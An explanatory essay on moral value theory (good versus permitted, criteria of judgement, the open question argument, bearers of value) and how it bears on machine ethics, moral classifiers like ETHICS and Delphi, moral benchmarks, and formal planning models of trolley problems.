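# Moral values as criteria of judgement, and what an AI system must settle in order to use them

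## Good, bad and acceptable as different kinds of moral judgement

A moral value, such as honesty, fairness or freedom from harm, is a respect in which things can be morally better or worse. People use moral values as criteria for judging whether an action, its consequences or a whole state of the world is good or bad, better or worse than something else, or acceptable or unacceptable. Value theory is the branch of philosophy that studies goodness and badness in general. Machine ethics, which studies how to make machines act ethically, needs the same vocabulary.

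"Good", "bad" and "acceptable" are different kinds of moral judgement, not three points on one scale. This distinction matters when testing the tempting claim that an AI system that acts or gives advice in a moral situation must already have settled, implicitly, what is morally valuable. The claim can be made about both language models and reinforcement learning agents. A language model has learned from large amounts of text to continue a text, and its developers have usually trained it further to follow instructions and norms. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to make its total reward as large as it can, using a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state.

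### Value, values and the moral domain

The value of an outcome is how good it is, while a person's values are the respects in which that person thinks things can be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) compares value to height. One state of affairs is better than another if its value is greater, just as one person is taller than another if her height is greater. It is natural, but not necessary, to go further and treat the amount of value as an amount of particular values, such as pleasure or knowledge, so that a world with more of them is better. One can opener can be better than another without containing more of some substance called can-opener value, and moral betterness may be similar.

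People also cannot compare two values in the abstract. "Is pleasure better than knowledge?" makes little sense until someone specifies how much of each, and "Is honesty better than kindness?" has the same problem.

The word "good" has several uses. The same encyclopedia entry gives four examples: "pleasure is good", "it is good that you came", "it is good for him to talk to her" and "that is a good knife". The last two are not by themselves moral judgements. "It is good for him to talk to her" concerns a person's welfare, while "that is a good knife" grades a thing as a member of its kind, the sense in which someone can be a good thief.

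Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) apply this vocabulary to reinforcement learning in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* and distinguish between normative domains. The same action can be legally right and prudentially right (in the agent's own interests) but morally wrong. A landlord who evicts a sick tenant on the first day the lease allows, in order to charge the next one more, may be an example. States, like actions, can be judged differently in different domains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a villain in excellent health. His health is good for him, but one can accept this and still deny that it is morally good, or even hold that it is morally bad. So a person who asks an adviser, human or machine, whether it would be good to take a job abroad may be asking about her own welfare, what she owes her ageing parents,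 or both.

### Good for its own sake and good as a means

Suppose someone asks why it is good to help people in need. One might answer that it is good for their needs to be met, that this is good because it brings them pleasure, and that pleasure is just good. The chain of reasons has to stop at something whose goodness does not derive from that of anything else. Philosophers say that this last thing has intrinsic value and that everything earlier in the chain has extrinsic value. Money is the standard example of something that is good only for what it leads to.

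People can agree that something is good but disagree about whether it is good in itself or as a means to something else. John Stuart Mill's theory committed him to the view that knowledge is good as a means to happiness, while G. E. Moore thought it good for its own sake. People can differ in the same way about a moral value such as honesty. One person tells the truth because lies tend to come out and destroy trust, another because she thinks truthfulness is good in itself. They will agree about most lies, but they will probably disagree about a harmless lie that nobody will ever discover. Knowing only that someone "values honesty" is not enough to predict how she would judge that lie.

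In 1983 the philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out that the traditional term "intrinsic" conflates two contrasts. One is between what is good as an end and what is good as a means. The other is between what is good because of its internal make-up and what is good because of its relations to other things. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may well be good for its own sake, and if so it is good because of its history, since an identical pen from the same box would lack that value. One might reply that the value really belongs to a larger state of affairs, the pen's having signed that document. *A Distinction in Value* argues instead that such states derive their value from the things in them. The dispute remains open. For moral criteria, the contrast between ends and means matters more, and "for its own sake" is a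 safer phrase for it than "intrinsic".

### Five differences between the good and the permitted

Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) divides ethical theory into two main branches, the theory of the right, which is about which actions are right and wrong, and the theory of value, which is about which states of affairs are good and evil. Pleasure and pain can be good or bad, but not right or wrong, because they are not actions. Words such as "required", "permitted" and "forbidden" are called deontic, and words such as "good", "bad" and "better" are called evaluative. *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting* (Berker, 2022) gives five reasons for keeping these two families of words separate.

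Required and permitted are duals, meaning that each can be defined using the other and "not". An act is required exactly when leaving it undone is not permitted, and permitted exactly when leaving it undone is not required. Forbidden can be defined in the same way, since an act is forbidden when not doing it is required. So if we knew whether every act and omission was permitted, we would also know which were required and which were forbidden. Good has no dual of this kind. If it would be good to visit a friend this evening, staying at home might also be good, or it might be bad or neither.

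Good and bad are also opposites of a different sort from permitted and forbidden. Being forbidden is simply not being permitted, much as being sober is not being drunk. Berker (2024), in *Is There Anti-Fittingness?*, calls such pairs privative opposites, and calls good and bad polar opposites. Badness is the reverse of goodness, as pain is the reverse of pleasure, so something can lack moral goodness without being bad, as a pebble does.

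Good and bad are gradable, since one lie can be worse than another, or only somewhat bad. Required and forbidden are not gradable. No required act is more required than another, and no act is slightly forbidden. People sometimes say that murder is "more forbidden" than shoplifting, but they seem to mean that murder is worse or that the penalty is heavier. Berker adds that a property can be gradable without coming in measurable degrees, which matters for any plan to put numbers on goodness. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, or if many pairs of things had no order, we could still make some comparisons, but goodness would not come in amounts.

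Good and bad have a neutral zone between them, but the deontic family has no matching zone between required and forbidden. In Berker's example, either of two antidotes would save a poisoned person. Giving antidote A is not required, because B would work as well, and it is not forbidden. But nobody would describe it as lying "in between" required and forbidden, in the way that an outcome can lie in between good and bad. Giving A is presumably also a very good thing to do, so calling an act "merely permitted" reveals little about its value.

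Finally, deontic status, unlike goodness, depends on the alternatives. Suppose a doctor has only one drug, which will save a patient's life but leave him deaf. She is required to give it. If she also had a drug that would save both his life and his hearing, giving the first one would be forbidden, even though surviving deaf would be just as good or bad an outcome as before.

There are two objections to this last difference. Absolutists hold that intentionally killing an innocent person is forbidden whatever the alternatives, so they will deny that deontic status always depends on the alternatives. Berker thinks absolutism is wildly implausible, but he does not need to refute it. His argument requires only that deontic status typically depends on the alternatives and that goodness does not. The second objection comes from linguistics, where some take "good" to mean "better than most things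 in a comparison class". Berker answers that the comparison class need not consist of the alternatives, and that whether x is better than y does not depend on what else was available. Knoks and Slavkovik's summary of Berker's list reverses this entry, so that goodness depends on the alternatives and rightness does not. The case of the two drugs is evidence against their version.

The two families can still be closely connected. Consequentialists, for instance, hold that an act is required when and because it has the best outcome. As Berker reads them, they make the required depend on the good. Since a thing cannot depend on itself, the two remain distinct even in the theory that connects them most closely.

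### Two readings of "acceptable"

"Acceptable" can express a judgement of permission or of value. If an inquiry finds a surgeon's conduct acceptable, it normally means that the conduct was permitted. If it finds the hospital's survival rate acceptable, it means that the rate is good enough, above some minimum on a scale from worse to better. A survival rate cannot be permitted, since it is not an action.

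The two readings of "acceptable", "good enough" and "permitted", are easy to confuse because both yield a yes or a no. "Good enough" sets a threshold on a scale, and everything above the threshold passes equally. Berker notes, in a different context, that a person with a billion dollars is not "more of a millionaire" than a person with a million dollars and one cent. But we can still ask how far above the threshold something falls and whether the threshold is in the right place. With "permitted", we usually ask about the alternatives instead.

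Whether an outcome is good enough is a separate question from whether the act that brings it about is forbidden. A medic with one dose and two dying patients cannot bring about a good enough outcome, but she does nothing forbidden by giving the dose to one of them. A charity that reaches its target by lying to donors does something forbidden, even though the outcome may be good enough.

Some philosophers deliberately connect the two readings of "acceptable", "permitted" and "good enough". Critics objected that consequentialism is too demanding if it permits only the act with the best results. One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Michael Slote, was that an act is permitted when its results are good enough. This is a substantive moral claim that needs an argument, and the double meaning of "acceptable" is not one. An engineer who lets a system take any action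 that scores above a threshold, and calls those actions acceptable, has taken the same kind of position, perhaps without noticing.

Researchers can also mistake different kinds of moral judgement for points on a single scale. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) gave people 32 moral scenarios, including two controls, and asked them to rate the main character's harmful action or omission from 1 to 7, with 1 labelled "Forbidden", 4 "Permissible" and 7 "Obligatory". Berker, who notes that the study has over a thousand citations, asks what a 3 could mean, since it is unclear how an act could be a little bit forbidden. A 5 is no clearer, because an act cannot be permissible and partly obligatory. Whatever is obligatory is also permissible, so the label at 4 excludes the label at 7 only if it means "merely permissible".

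The participants still answered, and their answers presumably reflected something, perhaps how bad they found the act or how sure they were that it was wrong. If they were rating badness, a lower average for one scenario is still some evidence that people thought that act worse than the other. The averages do not show how many people thought it was forbidden. A researcher who wants to know that should ask whether the act is forbidden, yes or no, and ask separately how bad it is.

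Berker, for that matter, files "unacceptable" under neither heading. On Berker's analysis, to call something unacceptable is to say that it is not fitting to accept it, and the fitting is a third family alongside the deontic and the evaluative. Fittingness is a matter of whether a response suits its object. Blame fits a transgression, and an admirable person is one whom it is fitting to admire. This is more than permission and less than requirement: to call the cats at a rescue centre lovable is to say more than that one may love them, yet nobody is obliged to love all thirty. Most authors have treated fittingness as a kind of permission or requirement, so Berker is arguing against the usual view. Berker's comparison of the three families comes out like this:

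| Feature | Required, permitted, forbidden | Good, neutral, bad | Fitting, unfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duality | Yes | No | No |
| Polar opposites | No | Yes | No |
| Gradable | No | Yes | Probably |
| Neutral state | No | Yes | No |
| Depends on alternatives | Yes | No | No |

### Judging in one respect and judging overall

Knoks and Slavkovik also distinguish between overall and contributory judgements, using a stock example. Someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner and, on the way, can save a drowning child only by breaking the promise. An overall judgement is the final assessment, which takes every morally relevant feature into account. In this case, it is that the rescue is required and going to dinner is forbidden. A contributory judgement counts towards the final assessment without settling it. Going to dinner is good in one respect, because it would keep a promise, and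 bad in another, because it would let a child die. The promise still matters even though it is outweighed, which helps to explain why the rescuer feels she owes her friend an apology despite having done what was right.

Evaluative words such as "good" combine much more easily with "in one respect" than deontic words such as "right" do. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, most philosophers who work on the structure of norms accept talk of what is good in a respect, but only a small fraction accept talk of what is right in a respect. Gradability, or whether something comes in degrees, may explain the difference. A promise gives a reason to act, and one reason can be stronger than another. Philosophers used to call such reasons "pro tanto duties", meaning duties as far as they go. Berker objects that this phrase is misleading because a duty cannot be stronger or weaker in the way a reason can.

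Many true descriptions of a situation have no bearing on the moral verdict. For someone deciding whether to give money to Doctors Without Borders, it matters that people are dying for want of a doctor, but not that the doctors are on average 179 centimetres tall. The relevant facts explain the verdict, and it takes a moral theory to explain why they are relevant. Two donors can therefore agree on those facts and on the verdict but disagree about why the deaths matter. A utilitarian would point to the bad consequences of not giving, and a Kantian to a failure to respect human dignity.

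"All things considered" can mean "overall" within morality, or it can refer to a verdict that weighs moral, prudential and all other considerations together. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any standpoint from which to reach the second kind of verdict. An adviser who recommends the safer job "all things considered" could mean either.

A moral value on its own supports only contributory judgements. Honesty, for example, makes an answer good in one respect, but whether to give the answer also depends on its other features.

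## What makes a value a criterion

Honesty can count in favour of an answer only if someone can tell honest answers from dishonest ones and treats the difference as important. The philosopher J. O. Urmson examined this kind of sorting in his 1950 article "On Grading", using apples as his model.

### Grading apples and grading people

In Urmson's example, a packer grades an apple "super" only if it has a certain size, ripeness and colour, and these features are the criteria for the grade. Brand Blanshard's *The Linguistic Retreat from Emotivism*, in the Gifford Archives, reports Urmson's conclusion that we also grade when we call a gun, a cricketer or a man good, and that "good" has the same sense each time, though the criteria change with the kind of thing.

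Real grading rules are more detailed. In the United States Department of Agriculture's *Apple Grades & Standards*, the grade "U.S. Extra Fancy" goes to apples that are, among other things, clean, free from decay and "fairly well formed". An inspector can look for decay, but deciding whether an apple is "fairly well formed" takes some judgement. The criteria for a grade can also differ between varieties. The federal rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, sets the minimum colour for this grade at 66 per cent for a Red Delicious and 50 per cent for a McIntosh.

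A feature becomes a criterion when people treat it as a reason for ranking a thing higher, or for accepting it. A packer who separates apples by variety has sorted them but not graded them, because the sorting doesn't imply that one pile is better than another. A person who uses honesty as a criterion both picks out the honest answers and counts their honesty in their favour.

Most arguments about goodness are about the facts. Suppose one neighbour calls Jones a good man and another disagrees because she has heard that he does not pay his debts. She will presumably grade him as good too once she learns that he does. But a communist and a democrat may know all the same facts about Jones and still disagree, because they judge a man by different criteria. Urmson saw that they cannot settle this by asking which criteria are morally better, since they disagree about what makes something morally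 better. They could ask which moral code is more enlightened, but "enlightened" is another grading word. Urmson hoped that people broadly agree on the criteria for an enlightened code, which are the health, wealth and happiness of those who live under it.

Blanshard found this position unstable because Urmson regarded calling something "good" as a choice, not as a judgement that could be true or false, yet wanted there to be reasons for thinking some criteria right. Blanshard replied that if labelling is a choice, so is selecting the criteria, and then there is no judgement for the reasons to support. Keeping Urmson's account of grading but dropping the claim about choice avoids this objection. The agreement on health, wealth and happiness would still be very limited, though, since the communist and the democrat may want all three but disagree about who should get how much.

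### The same word with different criteria

R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), separated the meaning of "good" from the criteria for applying it. For Hare, to call something good is to commend it, and so to guide choices. Someone who calls a knife good recommends it to people who want a knife, and her criteria are the facts she relies on, such as its sharpness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, the word also takes on descriptive content where people share standards for a kind of thing. A cook who hears there is a good knife in the drawer will expect a sharp one.

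Hare called the endorsement of a criterion a "decision of principle". Philippa Foot disagreed, according to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, because she thought people cannot simply decide such things. Her objection is plausible for knives. If someone commended a knife because it left the factory on a Tuesday, we would wonder what he was talking about rather than think he had an unusual criterion. A knife's purpose limits what can make it good, but it is harder to say what sets the limits for people.

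Hare's best-known argument for separating meaning from criteria concerns a missionary among cannibals. The islanders apply their word for "good" to people who are bold and collect many scalps, while the missionary applies his to people who are meek and gentle. If the criteria were part of the meaning, the two sides would be talking about different things and would not disagree. But they plainly disagree, so Hare concluded that their words mean the same thing. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) discusses the case but disowns its stereotypes.

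Plunkett and Sundell reject this last step. They argue that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree, because they may be disputing how to use it. Each side uses "good" in its own way and so presses the other to adopt that use. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation. On either account, two people can share the word, agree on all the other facts and still reach opposite verdicts.

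This can easily happen to annotators, the people developers pay to label examples that an AI system learns from. Suppose two annotators have to mark which answers to a patient's question are "respectful". If one marks down bluntness and the other evasion, they will give a blunt answer opposite labels even though neither has misread it, and nobody will be able to tell from the average of the two labels why they disagreed.

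*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 machines designed to be sensitive to ethical considerations. It says that consequentialists define a morally good action as one that maximises well-being or utility, while deontologists define it as one in line with moral rules or duties. By Hare's distinction, these are rival criteria for calling an action good, not rival definitions of "good", which is why the two camps can argue with each other. It is not always obvious which criteria a machine uses. Two philosophers and a computer scientist could not agree, even after several rounds of discussion, on how to classify the ethical theory in four of the papers.

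### The open question argument

A developer might hope to avoid disputes about criteria with a definition. If "good" simply meant "what the annotators approve", nobody could ask whether the annotators had the right criteria. G. E. Moore's open question argument, which he gave in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), opposes definitions of this sort. Moore's main example was "what we desire to desire", but he also says that asking whether something is good differs from asking whether people approve of it. Applied to annotators, the argument goes like this:

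1. If "good" means "approved by the annotators", then anyone who understands the words and knows that the annotators approve of an answer cannot sensibly wonder whether it is good. It would be like wondering whether a bachelor is unmarried.
2. People can sensibly wonder about this. Perhaps the annotators approved of the answer because it was fluent, and did not check it.
3. So "good" does not mean "approved by the annotators".

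Moore thought that every other definition would fail in the same way. He also denied that "good" is meaningless, since everyone understands the question "Is this good?". Shackel (2021) describes this as an argument by elimination, in which good must be complex, meaningless or simple, and the first two are ruled out. Moore had himself defined what one ought to do as what will produce the most good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Bertrand Russell used the open question against this definition, and Moore gave it up.

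Critics of the second premise say that the question may only look open. They argue that people can use a word competently without seeing everything it means, since otherwise a correct definition could never teach anyone anything. Moore's defenders answer that when a definition is correct, people eventually see that the question is closed. They say that however long people think about it, "pleasure is good" never looks like "pleasure is pleasure".

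According to the most influential reply, which dates from the 1970s, the conclusion about meaning is correct but doesn't tell us what goodness is. "Water" does not mean "H2O", and people could once sensibly wonder whether water was H2O, yet it is. Goodness could likewise be some natural property even though "good" is not a synonym for it. Some philosophers answer that the comparison fails because "water" stands for whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which chemistry can identify, while the meaning of "good" leaves nothing comparable to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds nothing like a consensus on the argument.

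Defining goodness as annotators' approval works badly whoever is right. If the two were the same thing, someone would have to discover that, as chemists discovered that water is H2O, and a developer could not make it true by stipulation. The definition would also leave annotators with no basis for judging an answer. Asking whether it was good would mean asking whether they were going to approve of it, and they cannot decide whether to approve by first finding out whether they will. Their approval can still be evidence that an answer is good, much as a doctor's opinion is evidence that someone is ill.

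### Learning values from behaviour alone

A developer can give up the definition and still want a system to learn its values by observing people. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that observation alone cannot supply those values. They borrow Moore's phrase "naturalistic fallacy" but apply it to inference rather than definition.

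"Few people tell the truth" would not establish "Not telling the truth is ethical", even if that conclusion were true, because the premise only reports what people do. Kim and colleagues state the general rule that if a full set of premises fully grounds a normative conclusion (one that evaluates or guides action), at least one of those premises is normative. They speak of "grounding" rather than entailment because "Few people tell the truth" entails "Either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical" without giving any support to the second half.

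A system is "mimetic", in their terms, if it imitates what people do or say, and "anchored" if it relies on normative concepts such as honesty and fairness. A mimetic system would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to a gunman who wants to know where your spouse is. Mimicry went wrong with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and misogynistic language from Twitter users. A robot wheelchair that learned from pedestrians to keep to the right did better, but only because those pedestrians behaved well. They suggest it might have learned to behave badly on a crowded street in New York.

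Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values would make the inference valid. Kim and colleagues reply that this premise is flawed, since most people cheat a little and do not want all the values they observe in others. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), by the same three authors, considers hiding bad behaviour from the machine. They think this reasonable, but the machine's values would then come from the trainers' principles, which the trainers would have to state and justify.

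This seems right, but it does not rule out treating behaviour as evidence of what people value. Most people who want machines to learn from human behaviour don't want them to copy all of it, and would allow for weakness and error. A man who keeps breaking his diet and regretting it probably values his health. This method also needs a normative premise, perhaps that what people value on reflection is worth pursuing. Kim and colleagues show that someone has to supply such a premise, but they do not show that this one is false.

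### Thick concepts and the pattern behind them

When we call something "good", we commend it but say very little about what it is like. When we call a prison guard "cruel", we condemn him and also say, roughly, that he makes people suffer, either willingly or without caring. Philosophers call "good" and "right" thin concepts, and "cruel", "brave" and "honest" thick concepts, because the thick ones describe and evaluate at once. Most of the values that people hope to give AI systems are thick.

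John McDowell, in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), rejected the view of Hare and others that a thick concept can be separated into a description and an attitude. On that view, a person who saw nothing wrong with cruelty could learn the description alone and pick out cruel acts as reliably as anyone else. But the acts that people call cruel may have nothing in common that can be stated without evaluative words. A surgeon who causes a great deal of pain is not cruel, while a boy who imitates a classmate's stammer for a few seconds is. An outsider with a list of such cases could not judge the next one unless he grasped the evaluative point of the word. McDowell did not require him to share the attitude, only to understand why someone might have it.

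Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that cruel acts must share a descriptive pattern that people can learn, even if nobody can put it into words. If two acts are alike in every descriptive respect, including their circumstances, either both are cruel or neither is. Children hear the word "cruel" applied to a limited number of acts and then apply it to new ones, mostly as other people do. If the acts had no descriptive pattern in common, the old cases would be no guide to the new ones, and the children's success would be a miracle.

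McDowell's defenders can accept that children learn a pattern and say that it is evaluative. On this view, children learn to see the stammering boy's humiliation as something that matters, and then notice similar things elsewhere. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that something in the descriptive facts must still trigger this reaction. The dispute is then about whether a learner without any such reaction could find the pattern.

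### Moral classifiers as a test

A moral classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to predict moral judgements, looks like such a learner. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral judgement. They avoided ambiguous dilemmas and discarded cases on which annotators disagreed too much. One part tests thick concepts directly. The model reads a short scenario and judges, for each of five character traits, whether a person in it displays that trait. It scores only if all five answers are right, which would happen about 8 per cent of the time with random guessing.

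The best model in the paper did this correctly about 64 per cent of the time on the ordinary test, but only about 38 per cent on a harder test, for which the researchers had selected examples that misled other models. Scores for everyday moral judgements fell similarly, with one model getting about 90 per cent on the ordinary test and 63 per cent on the harder one, where guessing would give 50. The models had apparently learned something about the traits and a good deal about which words usually appear with which labels.

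Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues released in 2021, was a more ambitious system, trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements to answer free-form questions about what was acceptable. Human judges accepted up to 92.1 per cent of its answers in the researchers' tests. Its answers approved of helping a friend but not of helping a friend spread fake news. But when the researchers put it online, the public soon found that it would endorse genocide if it made everybody happy. It seems to have learned that "makes everybody happy" usually goes with approval, without learning when that stops mattering.

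Language models have improved greatly since 2021, so these scores show what was possible then and do not set a limit. They give Jackson, Pettit and Smith some support, because a program that presumably cared about nobody could correctly apply words like "brave" to many scenarios it had never seen. The failures do not count much against the three, who claimed only that a pattern exists, not that a particular program would find all of it.

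McDowell's defenders can reply that the test was unfair, because people who already understood cruelty and courage wrote the scenarios and chose which details to mention. Someone who writes about a guard laughing while a prisoner begs has already picked out most of the details that make the scene cruel. The models were also trained on vast amounts of text by people who praise and condemn, so they may have picked up the evaluative pattern second-hand. A better test, though very hard to arrange, would use raw recordings of events and a learner that had never encountered an evaluative word except in the labels on its training examples.

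Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) objected to the whole enterprise in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, arguing that Delphi predicted what a crowd of annotators would say but presented its predictions as moral verdicts. The Delphi team's journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and reports limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. This more modest description largely answers the objection. It also changes what the accuracy figures mean, since a system that predicted people's judgements perfectly would repeat all their mistakes.

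### Whether a moral benchmark has a right answer

Researchers usually measure progress in AI with benchmarks. A benchmark is a dataset and a metric for scoring models on it, and the score is meaningful only if the dataset contains the right answers. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is, because no dataset contains the right answers to ethical questions.

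Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A researcher who scores a car by how closely it matches their responses measures its agreement with a particular set of people, not whether its decisions are right. Moreover, philosophers use such dilemmas to show where principles conflict, so it is a mistake to expect a list of correct answers.

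LaCroix and Luccioni think better data would not solve the problem. They say a moral benchmark presupposes both that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, a view called moral realism, and that we can know these facts. Philosophers dispute both claims. Emotivists hold that moral claims express feelings and are neither true nor false, and error theorists hold that such claims are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni do not try to settle whether realism is true, but they say that researchers may not simply assume it, and that if it is false there is nothing to score a model against.

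They illustrate their worry with a comparison to images, citing a finding that widely used datasets have wrong labels for an average of 3.3 per cent of their examples. To call a label wrong, one needs some way to check it other than the label itself. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", anyone can see the mistake by looking at the picture. It is less clear what one could check the labels in a moral dataset against.

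They add that their conclusion holds even if moral facts exist, because no dataset can cover the endless rare situations in the world. They call this the long tail problem. A mistake in one of these situations can do serious harm, whereas a chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can only lose the game.

The argument from rare situations is the weakest part of the case against moral benchmarks. Rare situations also cause problems for benchmarks of medical diagnosis, and nobody concludes that diagnoses have no right answers. A high score doesn't guarantee good conduct in unusual circumstances, but it can still measure something.

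The argument from realism is stronger, but it also proves less than LaCroix and Luccioni claim. Philosophers' disagreement about realism shows at most that a moral benchmark rests on a disputed assumption, not that one is impossible. A benchmark may not even need to assume realism. Many philosophers who reject independent moral facts still allow that moral claims can be correct or incorrect, for instance by the standards of a society. Even A. J. Ayer, a leading emotivist, conceded that in ordinary English one may call a moral verdict true. Blanshard, who quotes the concession, thought it empty, since Ayer still denied that such verdicts describe anything. But a benchmark needs only some defensible way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

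Many moral questions have a clear answer. It is wrong to torture a child for fun, and most people are surer of that than of any theory about the nature of moral facts. A test made up of such cases would have a usable answer key, and ETHICS avoids dilemmas to try to have one. Such a test would identify a system that endorses genocide, but it would show little about how a system handles hard cases, which is what we most want to know.

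LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because this makes researchers say which values they mean and whose. A benchmark can then have the more limited task of measuring how well a system applies the criteria of honesty that a particular group of people has written down. In the same way, the Department of Agriculture can check how well an inspector applies its criteria without settling what makes an apple good. A system that scored 95 per cent would be applying the group's criteria much as the group does, but a critic could accept the score and still think the criteria wrong.

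## Judging actions, effects and states

People can agree on their criteria for honesty and still apply them to different things. One person may judge what speakers say, another what their listeners come to believe, and a third how much honesty there is in a society. Philosophers call whatever someone judges good or bad a bearer of value. The bearers that matter most for morality are actions, their effects and whole states of the world.

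### What changes with the bearer

Suppose a car dealer thinks a car's brakes are worn but tells the buyer they are fine, and they happen to be fine. The dealer has lied, so the action is dishonest, but its effect is that the buyer believes something true. A dealer who mistakenly thinks worn brakes are fine, and says so, acts honestly but leaves the buyer with a false belief. To say which dealer did worse by the standard of honesty, we first have to decide whether we are judging the action or its effect.

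Effects also differ from states. An effect of an action is something that would not be the case without that action, while a state of the world includes everything that is the case, whoever brought it about. If a nurse walks past a patient who has fallen out of bed, the state she leaves behind is bad, but his fall was not an effect of her walking past.

Engineers who mean to judge states can easily end up judging effects instead. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) describes a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. An agent rates every fact by each value, and a fact passes if it meets the agent's standard for every value. A poor coffee, for instance, might meet a low standard for taste but not a high one. The planner may use only actions whose new facts all pass.

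The three researchers call this a form of consequentialism in which states only have to be good enough, but their rule tests only the facts that an action adds. A robot that followed it would never push a patient out of bed, but it could leave a patient who was already on the floor lying there. They also offer a stricter rule, under which an action must remove any unacceptable fact among its own starting conditions, though even this doesn't require the robot to choose an action that helps.

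### Consequentialism, constraints and double effect

The best-known moral theories differ in which of these things they judge. For consequentialists, what is required depends on what is good. On the more exact definition in *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011), the outcome of each action open to a person is the complete possible world it would bring about, and an action is right if and only if its outcome is best. So a consequentialist judges states and works out from them which actions are permitted. A lie counts against an action only if a world is worse for containing the lie.

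A constraint applies to the action itself. A constraint against lying forbids a lie because it is a lie, however good its effects. Philosophers call theories that contain such constraints deontological.

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, covers the action, its effects and how they are connected. It holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of doing good when she may not cause the same harm as a means. A doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to stop his pain, foreseeing that it could shorten his life, but she may not kill him to stop the pain. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, give four conditions. The action must be good in itself, or at least neutral. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one, and have no way to get the good without the bad. The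 bad effect must not produce the good effect. There must also be a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

### A number for every action and every fact

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, fit all three kinds of theory into one model of planning. The modeller builds it up as follows:

1. She lists the variables that matter, such as whether five people on a track are alive. A fact gives one variable a value, and a state gives every variable a value.
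2. She lists the actions that the agent can take. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it brings about. She also lists events that happen by themselves, such as a trolley rolling forward.
3. She specifies the initial state and the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other.
4. She gives a number, u, to every action and every fact. A negative number means morally bad, a positive number morally good, and zero neutral.
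5. She adds up the numbers of all the facts that hold in a state to get the value of that state: u(s) = Σ u(f), for every fact f that is true in s.

The numbers assigned to actions and facts need not match. On some moral views, an action can be bad even if none of its effects are.

The researchers test the model on two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it towards one man. In the other, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a big man off a footbridge into its path. The five people together count +5 if they live and −5 if they die, and the one man counts +1 if he lives and −1 if he dies. In both versions, the final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4 if the bystander acts and −5 + 1 = −4 if he does not. The act of pulling the lever counts 0, and the act of pushing the man counts −1.

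A test that uses only the value of the final state has to give the same answer in both cases. Some of the other tests separate them:

| Principle | A plan is permitted if | Lever | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable state is worth more than its final state | Permitted | Permitted |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not have prevented any bad fact in the final state | Forbidden | Forbidden |
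| Do no instrumental harm | no bad fact is a means to the goal | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | no action is bad, no bad fact is a means, some goal is good, no goal is bad, and the final state is worth more than 0 | Permitted | Forbidden |

The program tests whether a death is a means to the goal by deleting it from the effects of the action and running the plan again. If the man on the side track did not die, the five would still live, because the trolley would still have left their track, so his death is a side effect. If the big man did not end up dead on the track, the trolley would hit the five, so his death is a means.

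Lindner and colleagues also formalise a principle based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to cause harm or to let avoidable harm happen. In both trolley cases this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because whatever the bystander does, somebody dies whose death he could have prevented.

The tests differ in how much computation they need. To look for bad actions, a program only has to read through the plan once. To apply the utilitarian test, it has to rule out every better state that the agent could have reached. The researchers prove that this is as hard as planning itself, and no known planning method is always fast. Checking for bad actions is quick because the program doesn't have to consider the alternatives, which absolutists think are irrelevant to a ban on such actions.

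One problem with adding up facts, which Brown points out following Moore, is that two things may each be good alone but bad together, as two medicines can be. A modeller can add a separate fact for the combination, but only if she thinks of it.

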